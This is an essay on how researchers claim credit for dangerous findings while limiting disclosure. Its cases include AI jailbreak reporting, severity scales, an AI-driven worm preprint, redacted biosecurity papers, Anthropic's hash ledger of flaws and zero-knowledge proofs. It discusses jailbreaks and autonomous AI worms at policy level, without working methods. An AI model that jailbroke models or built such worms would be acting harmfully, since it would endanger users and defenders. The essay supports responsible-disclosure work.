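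Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure. In June 2026 the US government shut down access to Fable 5 over an alleged jailbreak, days after its launch, which gave Anthropic a strong reason to show that it handled such reports well. The risks also differ, because software owners can patch a flaw that a jailbroken model finds, but nobody can patch human biology. That difference justifies more secrecy about biological details, but it doesn't explain why a finder isn't allowed to mention a jailbreak that Anthropic has already fixed.

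Even the more open terms may let the company decide when researchers can disclose a flaw. Anthropic's policy for ordinary flaws requires researchers to say nothing until the company gives written notice, and it sets no limit on how long that can take. If the programme for Fable 5 works the same way, researchers could still wait indefinitely.

### Proposed repairs

The most basic proposal is legal protection. A company's terms of service may forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, and safety tests can involve both. MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* quotes Shayne Longpre, an MIT researcher, as saying that some people keep flaws secret because they fear losing their accounts or being prosecuted. Researchers with those fears can't safely claim credit under their own names.

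Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* summarises a 2025 proposal by 34 authors, including some who found the ChatGPT flaw. Developers would promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow published rules. Finders would use a standard form that records the system, the time, the flaw, how to reproduce it and how often it occurs. A new coordination centre would send each report to every affected organisation, set the publication date and handle requests for more time. The dated form could also support a claim to priority, although outsiders would have to trust the centre's records until it published them.

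Cattell and colleagues focus on disputes over whether something counts as a flaw. They would judge each report against the model card, a document in which the developer states what the model is for and what its limits are. If the developer rejected a report, the finder could appeal to an independent panel. The panel could examine the developer's confidential data and officially recognise the flaw, so the finder could get credit even if the developer objected. After a fix, an automated system would periodically retest the flaw in case it returned in a later version.

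This would partly solve the problem of incomplete fixes, since a recorded success rate is more informative than a company's statement that it has fixed the flaw. But developers write their own model cards, so they can exclude a flaw by listing it as a known problem that they can't or won't fix within a year. Cattell and colleagues would limit this by counting common uses of a model even if the developer never listed them.

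In July 2026, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues released FLARE-AI, a tool for reporting flaws that affect several companies. The existing forms they surveyed had between 7 and 53 fields, and researchers often had to enter the same information repeatedly. FLARE-AI has six required fields and produces one report that the finder can send to many developers, flaw databases and government agencies of their choice. According to Zhu and colleagues, the tool was still a demonstration at launch, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly.

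One recipient is the coordinator CERT/CC. Its experts can arrange disclosure with the affected companies, publish a note and give the flaw a number in the standard public catalogue, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Other researchers could then cite the catalogue entry. FLARE-AI itself offers little proof of priority, because by default it keeps no copy of a report. Longpre and colleagues chose this design partly because a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

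Telling more companies also increases the risk of a leak. If each recipient had a 2% chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak among twelve would be 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%. Project Zero normally tells only the vendor to limit this risk. But telling only one company about a flaw shared by several companies' AI models would leave the other companies' users unprotected, so some added risk of a leak is probably worth accepting.

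### Shared severity scales and a clearing house

The dispute over Fable 5 shows why a common measure of severity would help. Anthropic said at first that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. After reviewing the report with officials and partners, Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* that less capable models could find the same software flaws. Every model it tested could also reproduce the report's one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had a strong interest in this conclusion and ran the tests itself, and the two sides had no agreed scale that an outsider could use to check either position.

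The draft scale that Anthropic then published has five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and applies only to hacking. Assessors add up scores for how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack and how easily an attacker could obtain it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is rated 0 regardless of its other scores. Assessors can raise a rating if the developer has no near-term fix, but they can't lower it below the calculated level.

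The last of the four scores, which rates how easily attackers could obtain a method, could discourage finders from keeping methods confidential. A method that a trusted finder keeps confidential scores zero, while a public method gets full marks, so a finder who keeps quiet may receive a lower overall rating than one who posts the same jailbreak online. If companies based rewards on the overall rating, they would pay less to finders who kept quiet. They could avoid this by basing rewards on the other three scores.

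Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose eventually moving grading from the companies to an independent clearing house modelled on CERT/CC. It would accept jailbreaks all year, grade them on a public scale, and notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. When the embargo ended, it would pay the finder a bounty from a fund supported by the companies and help them publish under their own name. It would also publish statistics on how many jailbreaks it received, how serious they were and how long each model took to fix.

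The clearing house does more for priority than the other proposals, because the finder can expect both a date and public credit. It could also settle which of several finders reported a flaw first, which no single company can do for a flaw that several share. Companies already have a private alternative through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that has arranged for members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to exchange information about such flaws. That may speed up fixes, but it doesn't give the finder public credit.

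The proposal depends on companies joining and paying, and those with the weakest reporting channels have the least reason to do either. The clearing house would also need a rule for when to end the embargo on jailbreaks that have only a partial fix. It could end the embargo when the jailbreak's success rate falls below an agreed level, or it could wait a fixed period and then publish the finding without the method. The second rule seems safer for the finder, because under the first a company could extend the embargo by failing to fix the flaw.

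### Models that anyone can download

These repairs work less well for models with public weights. A coordination centre or FLARE-AI can tell the developer, the website that distributes the model and the companies that run it for customers. Those companies can add filters, and the website can post a warning, but neither can change a copy on an attacker's computer. Many people also alter a model and release their own version, which may have the same flaw. Longpre and colleagues leave the handling of flaws that spread this way for future work.

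Judging a flaw against the model card may not help either. Cattell and colleagues found the card for a model from the French company Mistral too sparse for their process, because Mistral intended others to build on the model and add their own protections. If a developer promises no safeguards, a jailbreak doesn't contradict the card. Legal protection also matters less, since a researcher who tests a private copy has no account to lose.

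A jailbreak in a downloadable model can get a higher severity rating because no fix exists. But assessors also compare each jailbreak with what existing tools already allow. Once a powerful model is available without effective safeguards, it counts as one of those tools, so jailbreaks of equally capable hosted models score lower. This is a reasonable way to measure added danger, but it means one developer's release can make another's weak safeguards look less serious.

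An embargo is still useful if the same flaw affects hosted models, because their owners can fix them before attackers learn the method. Once they have, waiting longer won't fix the downloaded copies. In the earlier calculation, f (the share of the loss that defenders can prevent) is close to zero for those copies. Publishing the full method then can't reduce misuse and may help attackers who would not have found it themselves. But people who rely on the model still need to know that its safeguards fail. The clearing house could tell them, and name the finder, without releasing the method.

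## Publishing the result while withholding the method or data

Researchers can claim a jailbreak without printing the prompt, and they can similarly publish a full paper while withholding dangerous material through redaction or managed access. Redaction means leaving specified details out of an otherwise public paper. Managed access means giving withheld data, code or methods only to vetted applicants under an agreement. Both put a dated claim on record. Redaction takes little work, but readers have to trust whatever depends on the missing part. Managed access lets some of them check it, as long as someone is willing to vet applicants until the material is no longer dangerous.

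Withholding the dangerous details may be enough to make a warning publishable. Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025) describes a team whose AI tool for designing medicines proposed 40,000 molecules resembling nerve agents in under six hours. The team published the warning but withheld the chemical structures, and it made none of the molecules. Readers could understand the danger without the structures, though they couldn't check the predictions.

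In the earlier model of publication, redaction helps most when attackers need the missing details much more than defenders do. When defenders could prevent half the loss, full publication had an expected loss of 0.40, compared with 0.30 for withholding everything. Suppose redaction halves the attackers' chance of getting a usable finding, from 0.8 to 0.4, and defenders can still prevent half the loss. The expected loss falls to 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, lower than either. But if defenders also needed the details and can now prevent only 30% of the loss, the expected loss is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, only slightly better than withholding everything.

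### The botulinum sequence withheld in 2013

In October 2013, Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon of the California Department of Public Health reported that bacteria from a sick infant made what they took to be a new type of botulinum toxin, the first in about 40 years. The antitoxins they tried gave poor protection. They withheld the toxin's genetic sequence until a treatment existed, with the agreement of the *Journal of Infectious Diseases*. US advisers had dropped a plan to redact two papers on H5N1 bird flu the year before.

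The danger turned out to be smaller than it looked. Other scientists published the strain's genome in late 2014. In 2015, a team led by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. Barash and Arnon kept the credit for finding an unusual toxin, but their claim that it was a new type was not generally accepted.

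Withholding the sequence left fewer people able to catch the mistake, though it didn't cause it. It also made the condition for release harder to meet, because outside laboratories needed the strain or its sequence to test whether a treatment worked. A redacted paper therefore needs some way for qualified researchers who doubt the result to see the missing part, and the 2013 papers did not offer one.

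### How Microsoft handled the Paraphrase Project

Ten years later, a team led by Microsoft faced the same problem and spent far longer on it. Laboratories usually order the DNA for a protein from a specialist company, whose software compares each order with known dangerous sequences, such as toxin genes. In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a scientist there, were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They used openly available AI tools to rewrite the sequence of ricin, a plant toxin, while trying to preserve the protein's shape. When they asked DNA companies to test thousands of the rewritten versions, the screening software let nearly all of them through.

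Horvitz and Wittmann dated their first internal report 27 October 2023, according to the project page, *The Paraphrase Project*. Horvitz recalled in The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* that the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council held up a copy at a workshop and told them they probably shouldn't distribute it.

The team then had to decide whom to tell. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, it settled on including anyone who already had the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours. Jacob Beal, whose company RTX BBN makes screening software, said there was "no point in trying to erect a door behind them". Telling these people would give them little they could not have worked out themselves. However, the rule considers ability but not motive, so it would be a poor guide in a field with many capable attackers.

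For ten months the team worked in confidence with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and officials. Wittmann said on a Microsoft podcast that the major screening systems had a first fix within a week or two. The team then widened its test from ricin to 72 toxins and viral proteins to make sure that the fix worked for more than ricin. Around July 2024, it told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with more than 40 members, about the weakness and where to get the updated software.

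Up to this point, the project was an ordinary coordinated disclosure, because there were vendors to warn and they could write a patch. The paper was more difficult. The team had a draft within a month of the discovery and then, by Wittmann's account, spent between a year and a half and two years deciding what the paper could responsibly include. Government agencies and outside experts gave contradictory advice. Some wanted full detail so that other people could build better defences, and some thought the possible harm was so great that nobody should share anything.

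The team posted a heavily redacted preprint in December 2024. According to The Tech, *Science* rejected its first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. Horvitz wasn't surprised, since the team wanted to prevent the wrong people from copying the work. Peer reviewers also asked for some of the withheld details. The team then proposed managed access run by the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. *Science* accepted this and published the paper on 2 October 2025.

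The published version contained much more than the preprint. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS, one of the co-authors, said on the podcast that the group had asked what someone could do with each item and whether making it public would change the risk. On that basis, they decided that much of what they had first withheld could be published. Releasing too little and adding more later is safer than the reverse, but for ten months other researchers had to work without details that the group eventually judged harmless.

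### Screening before and after the fix

In the first test, up to 100% of the ricin variants escaped detection, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that the larger test used about 76,000 designs based on the 72 proteins. The original tools varied widely, and some caught hardly any of the designs most likely to work. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reports that after the fix, the tools caught an average of 97% of the designs that seemed more likely to keep their function.

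That leaves about 3% of the more likely designs undetected, but nobody knows how many of them would have been toxic, because the team worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, told Michigan Public that a laboratory test would be an important reality check, though treaties against biological weapons might rule it out.

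Later work was mostly reassuring. In July 2026 the same team published a harder version of the test in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026). Two of the four patched tools performed well without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades. The paper also cites a laboratory study with harmless proteins, which suggested that the AI design tools it tested may not be good enough to make a protein that both works and evades the patched software. The team still expects this kind of screening to become less effective as design tools improve.

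### How a researcher asks for the withheld material

An applicant first tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do with the material. A committee of biosecurity experts then reviews the request. The authors sorted the material into tiers by how much it would help someone who wanted to do harm, and the committee's criteria depend on the tier. Alexanian described three sensitive tiers: the redesigned protein sequences, the same sequences with a record of which ones the screening caught, and the code that produced them.

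The committee starts by assuming that most applicants with a recognisable institution, or a good explanation for not having one, should get access. It looks for reasons to exclude an applicant, tells those it rejects why, and lets them reply. Successful applicants sign a usage agreement suited to the tier, including non-disclosure terms, and then receive the data.

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says that the material can be declassified when the risk subsides and that another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently. This arrangement improves on that of the 2013 botulinum papers, which had a condition for release but nobody outside the author team to decide when it was met.

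IBBIS is not fully independent of the work it guards, because one of its staff is a co-author and Microsoft supplied the money. This would matter most if an applicant wanted to show that the paper was wrong. Publishing the number of applications, approvals and refusals would help outsiders judge whether the scheme is fair, but IBBIS does not seem to have done so. It is unclear whether many researchers have used the scheme, or whether anyone outside the team has reproduced the results.

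Approving more users also makes a leak more likely, just as telling more companies about a jailbreak does. If each of 50 users independently had a 1% chance of losing or leaking the files, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39%. The tiers reduce this risk because a researcher who needs only the sequences doesn't receive the code.

### What the wait cost in priority

The finding took 23 months to go from the first internal report to publication in *Science*. The authors risked losing priority for only about the first 14, because the December 2024 preprint was a public, dated claim, even though it left out most of the sensitive detail.

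Fourteen months is still a long time in a fast-moving field. If rivals published the same result once every ten months on average, there was a 75% chance that one would do so before the preprint. With the 21% citation penalty that Hill and Stein measured, the expected loss of citations is about 16%. If a rival published only every 33 months or so, the chance falls to 34% and the expected loss to 7%.

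No rival seems to have published first. A biosecurity researcher outside the project told The Tech that the paper was one of the first to offer "really clear evidence" of the problem. The authors were also unusually well protected if someone else had published before them. DNA companies and White House officials had seen the 2023 report and could have confirmed its date, and Horvitz's career did not depend on one more paper. A doctoral student with the same result would have had neither advantage.

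Part of the delay also did little for safety. There was a strong case for silence until July 2024, because most DNA companies didn't know about the weakness. The preprint came out five months later, and that time went to settling what a redacted version could include. At a rate of one rival every ten months, those five months alone carried a 39% chance of being scooped. Wittmann hopes other teams will need less time now that they have an example to copy, and IBBIS is discussing similar schemes with other groups.

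### The AI worm preprint

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues had no patch to wait for when they published *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* in June 2026. They reported that an AI-driven worm, malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine, spread without human help to an average of 62% of the 33 machines on an isolated test network during week-long trials. They describe this as the first demonstration of its kind, and argue that commercial AI companies' safety controls would not stop such a worm because it doesn't use those companies' services.

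Guan and colleagues discuss misuse before the introduction. They say they left out parts of the method, the software built around the AI model, and experimental details that readers don't need to understand the results. For each item, they considered how much removing it would hurt other researchers' ability to understand the threat. They are not releasing the source code, configuration or experimental data.

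They also limited the danger while developing the worm, by deciding against improvements that would have made it harder to detect unless these were needed to show that the threat was credible. This is probably more reliable than redaction, because nobody can leak a feature that was never built.

Before posting, the team asked several offices at its university for guidance and told several Canadian government bodies about the threat. It invited other governments to get in touch. The preprint doesn't name the bodies or describe their advice, so readers can't tell whether anyone argued against publication.

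The worm paper went online while it was still under peer review. This gave its authors an early claim to priority and defenders an early warning, but no journal's reviewers had yet judged whether the redactions were right. In the Paraphrase case, reviewers pushed for more disclosure. If the worm paper's reviewers do the same, managed access could again be the solution. The authors say they are working with the university on an access process for vetted researchers and will release the test environment, without the worm, when the paper is formally published.

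Until that process opens, outsiders have to take the 62% figure on trust. They would particularly want to check how closely the test network resembled a real one, because the researchers chose its weaknesses. They may be able to do this using the test environment, without handling the worm.

### How much disclosure a claim needs

Safety researchers have no agreed standard for how much a redacted paper must still show. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes one as part of a wider code for the field. The code includes four levels of disclosure, intended to reconcile openness with information hazards and commercial secrets, and a procedure for settling disputes about what is too hazardous to release. It is meant to let independent reviewers, funders and oversight bodies inspect the evidence for a safety claim and contest it.

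By that standard, the Paraphrase paper does better than the worm preprint, because sceptics can apply for the evidence. The table breaks both cases into the four parts of a result and adds a third, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), which measured how well eight downloadable models resist known jailbreaks.

| Part of the result | Paraphrase Project | AI worm | Jailbreak benchmark |
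|---|---|---|---|
| The fact | Public since December 2024 | Public since June 2026 | Public since October 2026 |
| The evidence | Overall detection rates public, results for each sequence on request | Overall rates of spread public, data restricted | Overall rates public, full records for authorised auditors and trusted researchers |
| The method | Public, apart from sensitive details | General design public, key parts left out | Test procedure public, attack details left out |
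| The materials | Sequences and code on request through IBBIS | Code restricted, vetted access planned | Prompts, templates and code withheld |

Across all the models in the benchmark, jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%. But Maple and colleagues also found that the AI models they used as judges tended to mark safe answers as unsafe, and they had to drop one of their twelve attacks from the analysis because of a problem with the judging. Readers can't recalculate the scores without the withheld prompts and answers. The secrecy is also meant to stop developers from training their models to pass this particular test. That reason would hold even if the attacks were harmless, so an auditor would still need access to the withheld material to check the scores.

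Giving researchers access to check a result achieves little if none of them do so. In a pilot study, Navaie looked at ten papers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim, and only one met the pilot's criterion for transparency. The sample is tiny, and Navaie coded the papers alone. But if the pattern holds more widely, redaction mostly prevents checks that other researchers would rarely attempt, and a scheme like the one at IBBIS may have to recruit people to do replications as well as vet those who apply. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, might eventually let readers check some claims without access to the withheld material.

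### Whether AI can fill in what authors leave out

Redaction protects people only while the missing part is hard to work out. Experts could always work out some of it, as the Paraphrase team recognised when it decided whom to tell. The team withheld its code mainly so that less skilled people would have to assemble their own from open tools. Those people fall in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", and AI models that write code can do much of that work for them.

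In 2025, OpenAI's PaperBench tested whether AI agents could replicate 20 machine learning papers without seeing the original code, and the best agent earned 21% of the available marks. Models have improved much since, so the figure is useful only as a starting point. Those papers also described their methods in full, which a redacted paper does not.

More recent evidence comes from software flaws, where public notices often describe a flaw without explaining how to exploit it. Guan and colleagues report that the model behind the worm used public advisories to exploit three flaws that were disclosed only after its training had ended. This fits with the 30-minute attack that Himanshu Anand built from published patches and the browser attacks that GLM-5.3 built from public information. No model in these tests was asked to restore the redacted parts of a research paper, but the results suggest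 that leaving out working code now gives much less protection against people with a capable model.

Withheld software attacks are the easiest to reconstruct, because an AI agent can run an attack, see it fail and try again. Biology is slower because a model can propose a protein, but someone has to make it in a laboratory to learn whether it works. Experimental data should therefore be harder to reconstruct than code. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) provides some direct evidence from two biological AI models, ESM3 and Evo 2, whose developers left certain virus data out of training. Both models did substantially worse on tasks involving those viruses, so they could not make up for the missing data from everything else they had learned.

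In the model at the start of this section, redaction cut the attackers' chance to 0.4. If AI raises that chance to 0.6, the expected loss is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, the same as for withholding the whole finding. Authors could test this before publishing by giving the redacted draft to a capable model in a secure setting and seeing how much of the missing part it can restore.

### Proposals for wider managed access

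Partly because of the results for ESM3 and Evo 2, several groups proposed in 2026 to extend managed access from single papers to whole classes of biological data and tools. In *Science* in February, Bloomfield, Black, Crook and colleagues suggested five Biosecurity Data Levels, modelled on laboratory safety levels. Most biological data would stay open. The controls would apply to new data on viruses, especially data that link a virus's genes to how easily it spreads or how severe a disease it causes. EBRC (2026), a US consortium for engineering biology, wants the federal government to build the infrastructure for sharing sensitive data in this way.

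*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) applies the same idea to AI models. It sets out four levels of risk, with checks on users that range from none to requiring documents about the specific project and oversight by the user's institution. Carter and Butchello favour letting people use a risky model over the internet instead of downloading it, so that the developer can watch for misuse and keep the safeguards in place. The nonprofit NTI, which published the framework, plans to define the levels more precisely and build a platform to demonstrate the system.

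Such controls could do harm in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) points out that the data levels might have restricted much of the early research on the new coronavirus, including studies of how mutations affected its ability to enter cells and escape antibodies. Vaccine developers needed that information quickly. A month-long committee review of each request would be tolerable for the Paraphrase data, because the companies already had their fix, but not during the first weeks of a pandemic.

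Managed access also does little for a scientist's career. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, by an academic at the University of Virginia who serves on promotion committees, notes that these committees took years to start crediting open-source software. Most still wouldn't count a managed release as a comparable contribution. The laboratory would also have to pay for hosting and vetting for years after the grant ended. Microsoft could cover that cost with an endowment, but few university laboratories could afford one.

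## Proving priority without revealing the finding

Rivals and attackers can still learn roughly what the finding is from a redacted paper. Researchers who want to hide even that can write the finding down, create proof of the document's date, and reveal the contents once the danger has passed. Scientists did this with sealed envelopes in the seventeenth century, and cryptography now makes it possible without an envelope or anyone to guard it.

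### Sealed letters and held papers

Mathematicians were leaving sealed packets with the French Academy of Sciences by 1697. In 1701 Johann Bernoulli sent the Academy his solutions to a set of problems and asked it not to open them until his brother and rival Jakob had published his own. The Academy dates its formal collection of sealed letters from 1735 and had received more than 18,000 by 2012, according to Pour la Science (2013), a French science magazine.

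Under the Académie des sciences' *Règlement des plis cachetés* (2004), a sealed letter establishes a definite date for a discovery without publishing it. Staff write the date and a serial number on the envelope, in a register and on the author's receipt. The author can take the letter back unopened or, after two years, ask a committee to open it. The Academy may open any letters that remain sealed after 100 years. A letter does not confer patent rights.

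Few authors asked for their letters back or had them opened, perhaps because they wanted them only in case a rival appeared. A letter could help when a rival did appear. In December 1846 the American Charles Jackson sent the Academy a sealed account of how ether dulls pain. The Academy opened it the next month and later gave prizes to both Jackson and William Morton, who also claimed the discovery. Wolfgang Doeblin, a mathematician serving in the French army, deposited his work on randomly moving particles in February 1940 and died a few months later. Nobody opened his letter until 2000, when mathematicians recognised him as a pioneer.

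Journals can also establish priority by recording when they receive a paper and delaying its publication. In January 1941, Glenn Seaborg, Edwin McMillan and two colleagues sent *Physical Review* their evidence for a new element, later named plutonium. A second letter followed in March, and they voluntarily withheld both until after the war. *Radioactive Element 94 from deuterons on uranium* (Seaborg, McMillan and colleagues, 1946) included a note giving the original date of receipt, 28 January 1941. Seaborg and McMillan shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

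*How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (APS News, 2024) describes letters that show how loosely the physicists handled the release. In March 1946 the journal's editor, John Tate, sent 18 withheld letters and articles for publication, then asked Edward Condon, president of the American Physical Society, whether to stop. Condon thought more delay would only hold back research, but suggested asking Richard Tolman, who had chaired the bomb project's declassification committee. Tolman replied that the papers belonged to their authors, though a prudent editor would consult the project's declassification office. It is unclear whether Tate did. The papers came out in April, months after the project's official history had already described plutonium.

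Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski, two members of Joliot's group in Paris, fled to Britain in 1940 and left papers on reactors and plutonium with the Royal Society. According to the Society's archivist, Mills (2018), it agreed to keep them sealed "until conditions allow" publication. The war ended in 1945, but the envelopes stayed shut until 2007. A sealed deposit therefore needs both a condition for opening it and a person responsible for doing so.

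### How a hash commitment works

A sealed letter is only as reliable as the institution that keeps it, since someone there could lose it, read it or swap it for another. With a hash commitment, the author keeps the document and publishes only a short code computed from it.

The code comes from a hash function, a public calculation that turns a document of any length into a code of fixed length. The same document always gives the same code, while changing one comma gives a completely different one. To commit to a document, the author picks a long random number r, joins it to the document and publishes the result:

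c = H(r + document)

Here H is the hash function, and the plus sign means joining the two texts end to end. When it is safe to publish, the author reveals r and the document. Anyone can then repeat the calculation and check that it gives c.

A good commitment is *hiding*, meaning nobody can learn anything about the document from the code, and *binding*, meaning the author cannot later produce a different document that fits the same code. The random number keeps the document hidden even when its contents are easy to guess.

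As a toy example, suppose a team wants to commit to a test score of 73. In place of a real hash function, the team cubes the score, divides by 1,013 and keeps the remainder, which is 25 because 73³ = 389,017 = 384 × 1,013 + 25. If the team published 25, a rival could try every score from 0 to 100 and find that only 73 gives 25.

To hide its score of 73, the team puts a random three-digit number, 482, in front of it to make 48273. The calculation now gives 406. Nearly every two-digit score gives 406 when joined to some three-digit number, so a rival who sees 406 learns almost nothing about the score. Later the team reveals 482 and 73, and anyone can check that they give 406.

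However, this toy code isn't binding. The number 34091 also gives 406, so the team could claim that its random number was 340 and its score was 91. Real codes prevent this by being much longer. SHA3-512, a standard hash function, has 2⁵¹² possible codes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two documents that share one. A random number of 128 binary digits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many for a rival to try.

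### What a commitment leaves unproved

A commitment can help a second team prove that it worked independently. If the team published a hash of its document before the rival's paper came out, it must have had the document by then. The date has to come from a source the team doesn't control, such as a preprint server or a newspaper, because the team could backdate a hash on its own website.

The hash also doesn't show that the finding is true. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, and deposited sealed letters before four of his 14 papers on it. Other scientists deposited letters on N-rays too. Then the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory and secretly removed a prism that the apparatus needed. Blondlot's assistant still reported seeing the rays, which do not exist. Neither Blondlot nor the others ever asked the Academy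 to open their letters.

Authors can also commit to many claims and reveal only the ones that turn out well. Suppose a team suspects that one of 20 encryption methods is weak but doesn't know which. It could write 20 reports, each naming a different method, and publish a hash of each. If someone later breaks one of the methods, the team can reveal the matching report and seem to have known all along. A team can do this with vague claims but not with a working attack, because it would have to find the attack before including it in a report.

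Readers can guard against selective revealing if all of an author's commitments appear on one public list and the author must eventually open every one. Limiting the number of commitments would also help. The French Academy accepts only two letters a year from each author, which makes it hard to cover every possibility. But these measures don't show who did the work, because someone who obtained a leaked report could also hash it.

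### Anthropic's ledger of hidden flaws

Anthropic uses hash commitments for the software flaws its models find. It says its public ledger held 7,349 SHA-3-512 hashes on 2 November 2026. Each is the hash of a document that names the project and describes the flaw, its location, how to reproduce it and Claude's estimate of its severity. The document includes a hash of the file that demonstrates the flaw, but not the file itself. Anthropic can therefore publish the document, withhold the file and still prove later which file it had.

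Anthropic doesn't list a random number among the document's contents. That probably does little harm here, because an attacker would have to guess a long technical description word for word. A team committing to one short sentence should include a random number, because the sentence would be easier to guess.

At first, an entry shows only the hash and a commitment date. Once Anthropic has reported the flaw to the maintainers, the entry also shows its status, severity and date of discovery. When the disclosure period ends, Anthropic adds the project, the type of flaw and the full document, which anyone can hash and compare with the original hash. Anthropic never removes a hash, even if it withdraws the finding.

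The ledger followed complaints that outsiders couldn't check Anthropic's claims. In April the company said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, but VulnCheck could trace only 40 entries in the public catalogue to Anthropic's researchers. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, objected that the seven pages on this danger in the model's 244-page system card cited no catalogued flaw and gave no baseline for comparison.

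Hashes alone could not settle the matter, and Anthropic revealed the contents slowly. Garrity (2026), a researcher at VulnCheck, noted in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the ledger still showed only the original 27 fixed flaws nearly three weeks after its launch in May. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 2,736 entries after a large update in late August. Anthropic had marked 202 of them (7%) as fixed and withdrawn another 245. Most of the rest were with maintainers and still hidden. Anthropic publishes no running total of the entries it has revealed.

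A company that commits to findings before maintainers have judged them can expect to withdraw some. For example, the maintainer of curl received five vulnerability reports from Mythos Preview and concluded that one was a real vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms.

The dates are a more serious weakness. In May, Anthropic promised in its *Disclosure ledger* to publish each hash immediately after an outside firm confirmed the flaw, "as proof of possession", but it updated the ledger in large batches. Anthropic now says the commitment date comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. Outsiders can therefore rely only on the date of the first public copy of the ledger that contains the hash.

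Proof of priority matters because other people are finding the same flaws. Garrity found 18 opened entries where a patch existed before Anthropic reported the flaw. Anthropic may have found some of these flaws first and been slow to report them, or someone else may have found them first. Only a hash that was demonstrably public before the patch would settle the question in Anthropic's favour.

The ledger makes it harder for Anthropic to revise its claims afterwards. Each hash covers Claude's original severity rating, so the company can't quietly lower a rating that proves too high. Among the entries that had ratings from both Claude and the maintainers in August, Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

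### Zero-knowledge proofs

Readers can't check what a hash commitment contains until the author reveals it, whereas a zero-knowledge proof lets them verify immediately that a statement is true without learning anything else.

A standard illustration uses two balls, one red and one green, and a colour-blind friend who thinks they are identical. The friend holds them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. A person who can see the colours says whether he swapped them. Someone guessing would be right half the time, so the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. The friend is eventually convinced that the balls differ but still doesn't know which is red.

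In 2021 two teams funded by the US defence research agency DARPA used zero-knowledge proofs for software flaws. One team took about eight minutes to convince another party that a known flaw existed in a tool for making Game Boy Advance graphics. The other proved, without showing how, that it could open a smart lock. The second team's proofs took 23 to 256 seconds to check on a desktop computer, according to DARPA's *Researchers Demonstrate Potential for Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Vulnerability Disclosure* (2021).

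A newer tool, the zero-knowledge virtual machine, extends the method so that researchers can prove anything about a secret that a program can check. It runs an ordinary program on a secret input and produces a short proof that the program ran correctly and gave a certain output. If the program adds two numbers and the output is 5, readers know that the secret numbers add up to 5, but not whether they were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

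### Google's elliptic-curve circuits

On 31 March 2026, Google used this tool to announce a faster way for a future quantum computer to break elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and most other cryptocurrencies. Babbush and Neven (2026) estimate in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that the attack would take a few minutes and need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer), about a 20-fold reduction. No such machine existed, but the estimate affects how soon people need to switch to post-quantum cryptography.

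The saving came from two new circuits, or sequences of steps for the quantum computer to carry out. Google withheld them. Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who found the main improvement, writes in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that he had published similar work before without trouble, but this time colleagues and others questioned whether he should. If quantum computers arrived within a few years, some companies would not have replaced their cryptography in time, and details of the attack might help attackers more than defenders. As a compromise, Google published a proof that the circuits existed.

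Babbush and Neven add that because the value of cryptocurrencies depends on public confidence, an unfounded claim that someone can break them could do damage by itself. Google therefore wanted to give readers strong evidence for its numbers without revealing the circuits. It consulted the US government first and urged other teams to adopt the same approach.

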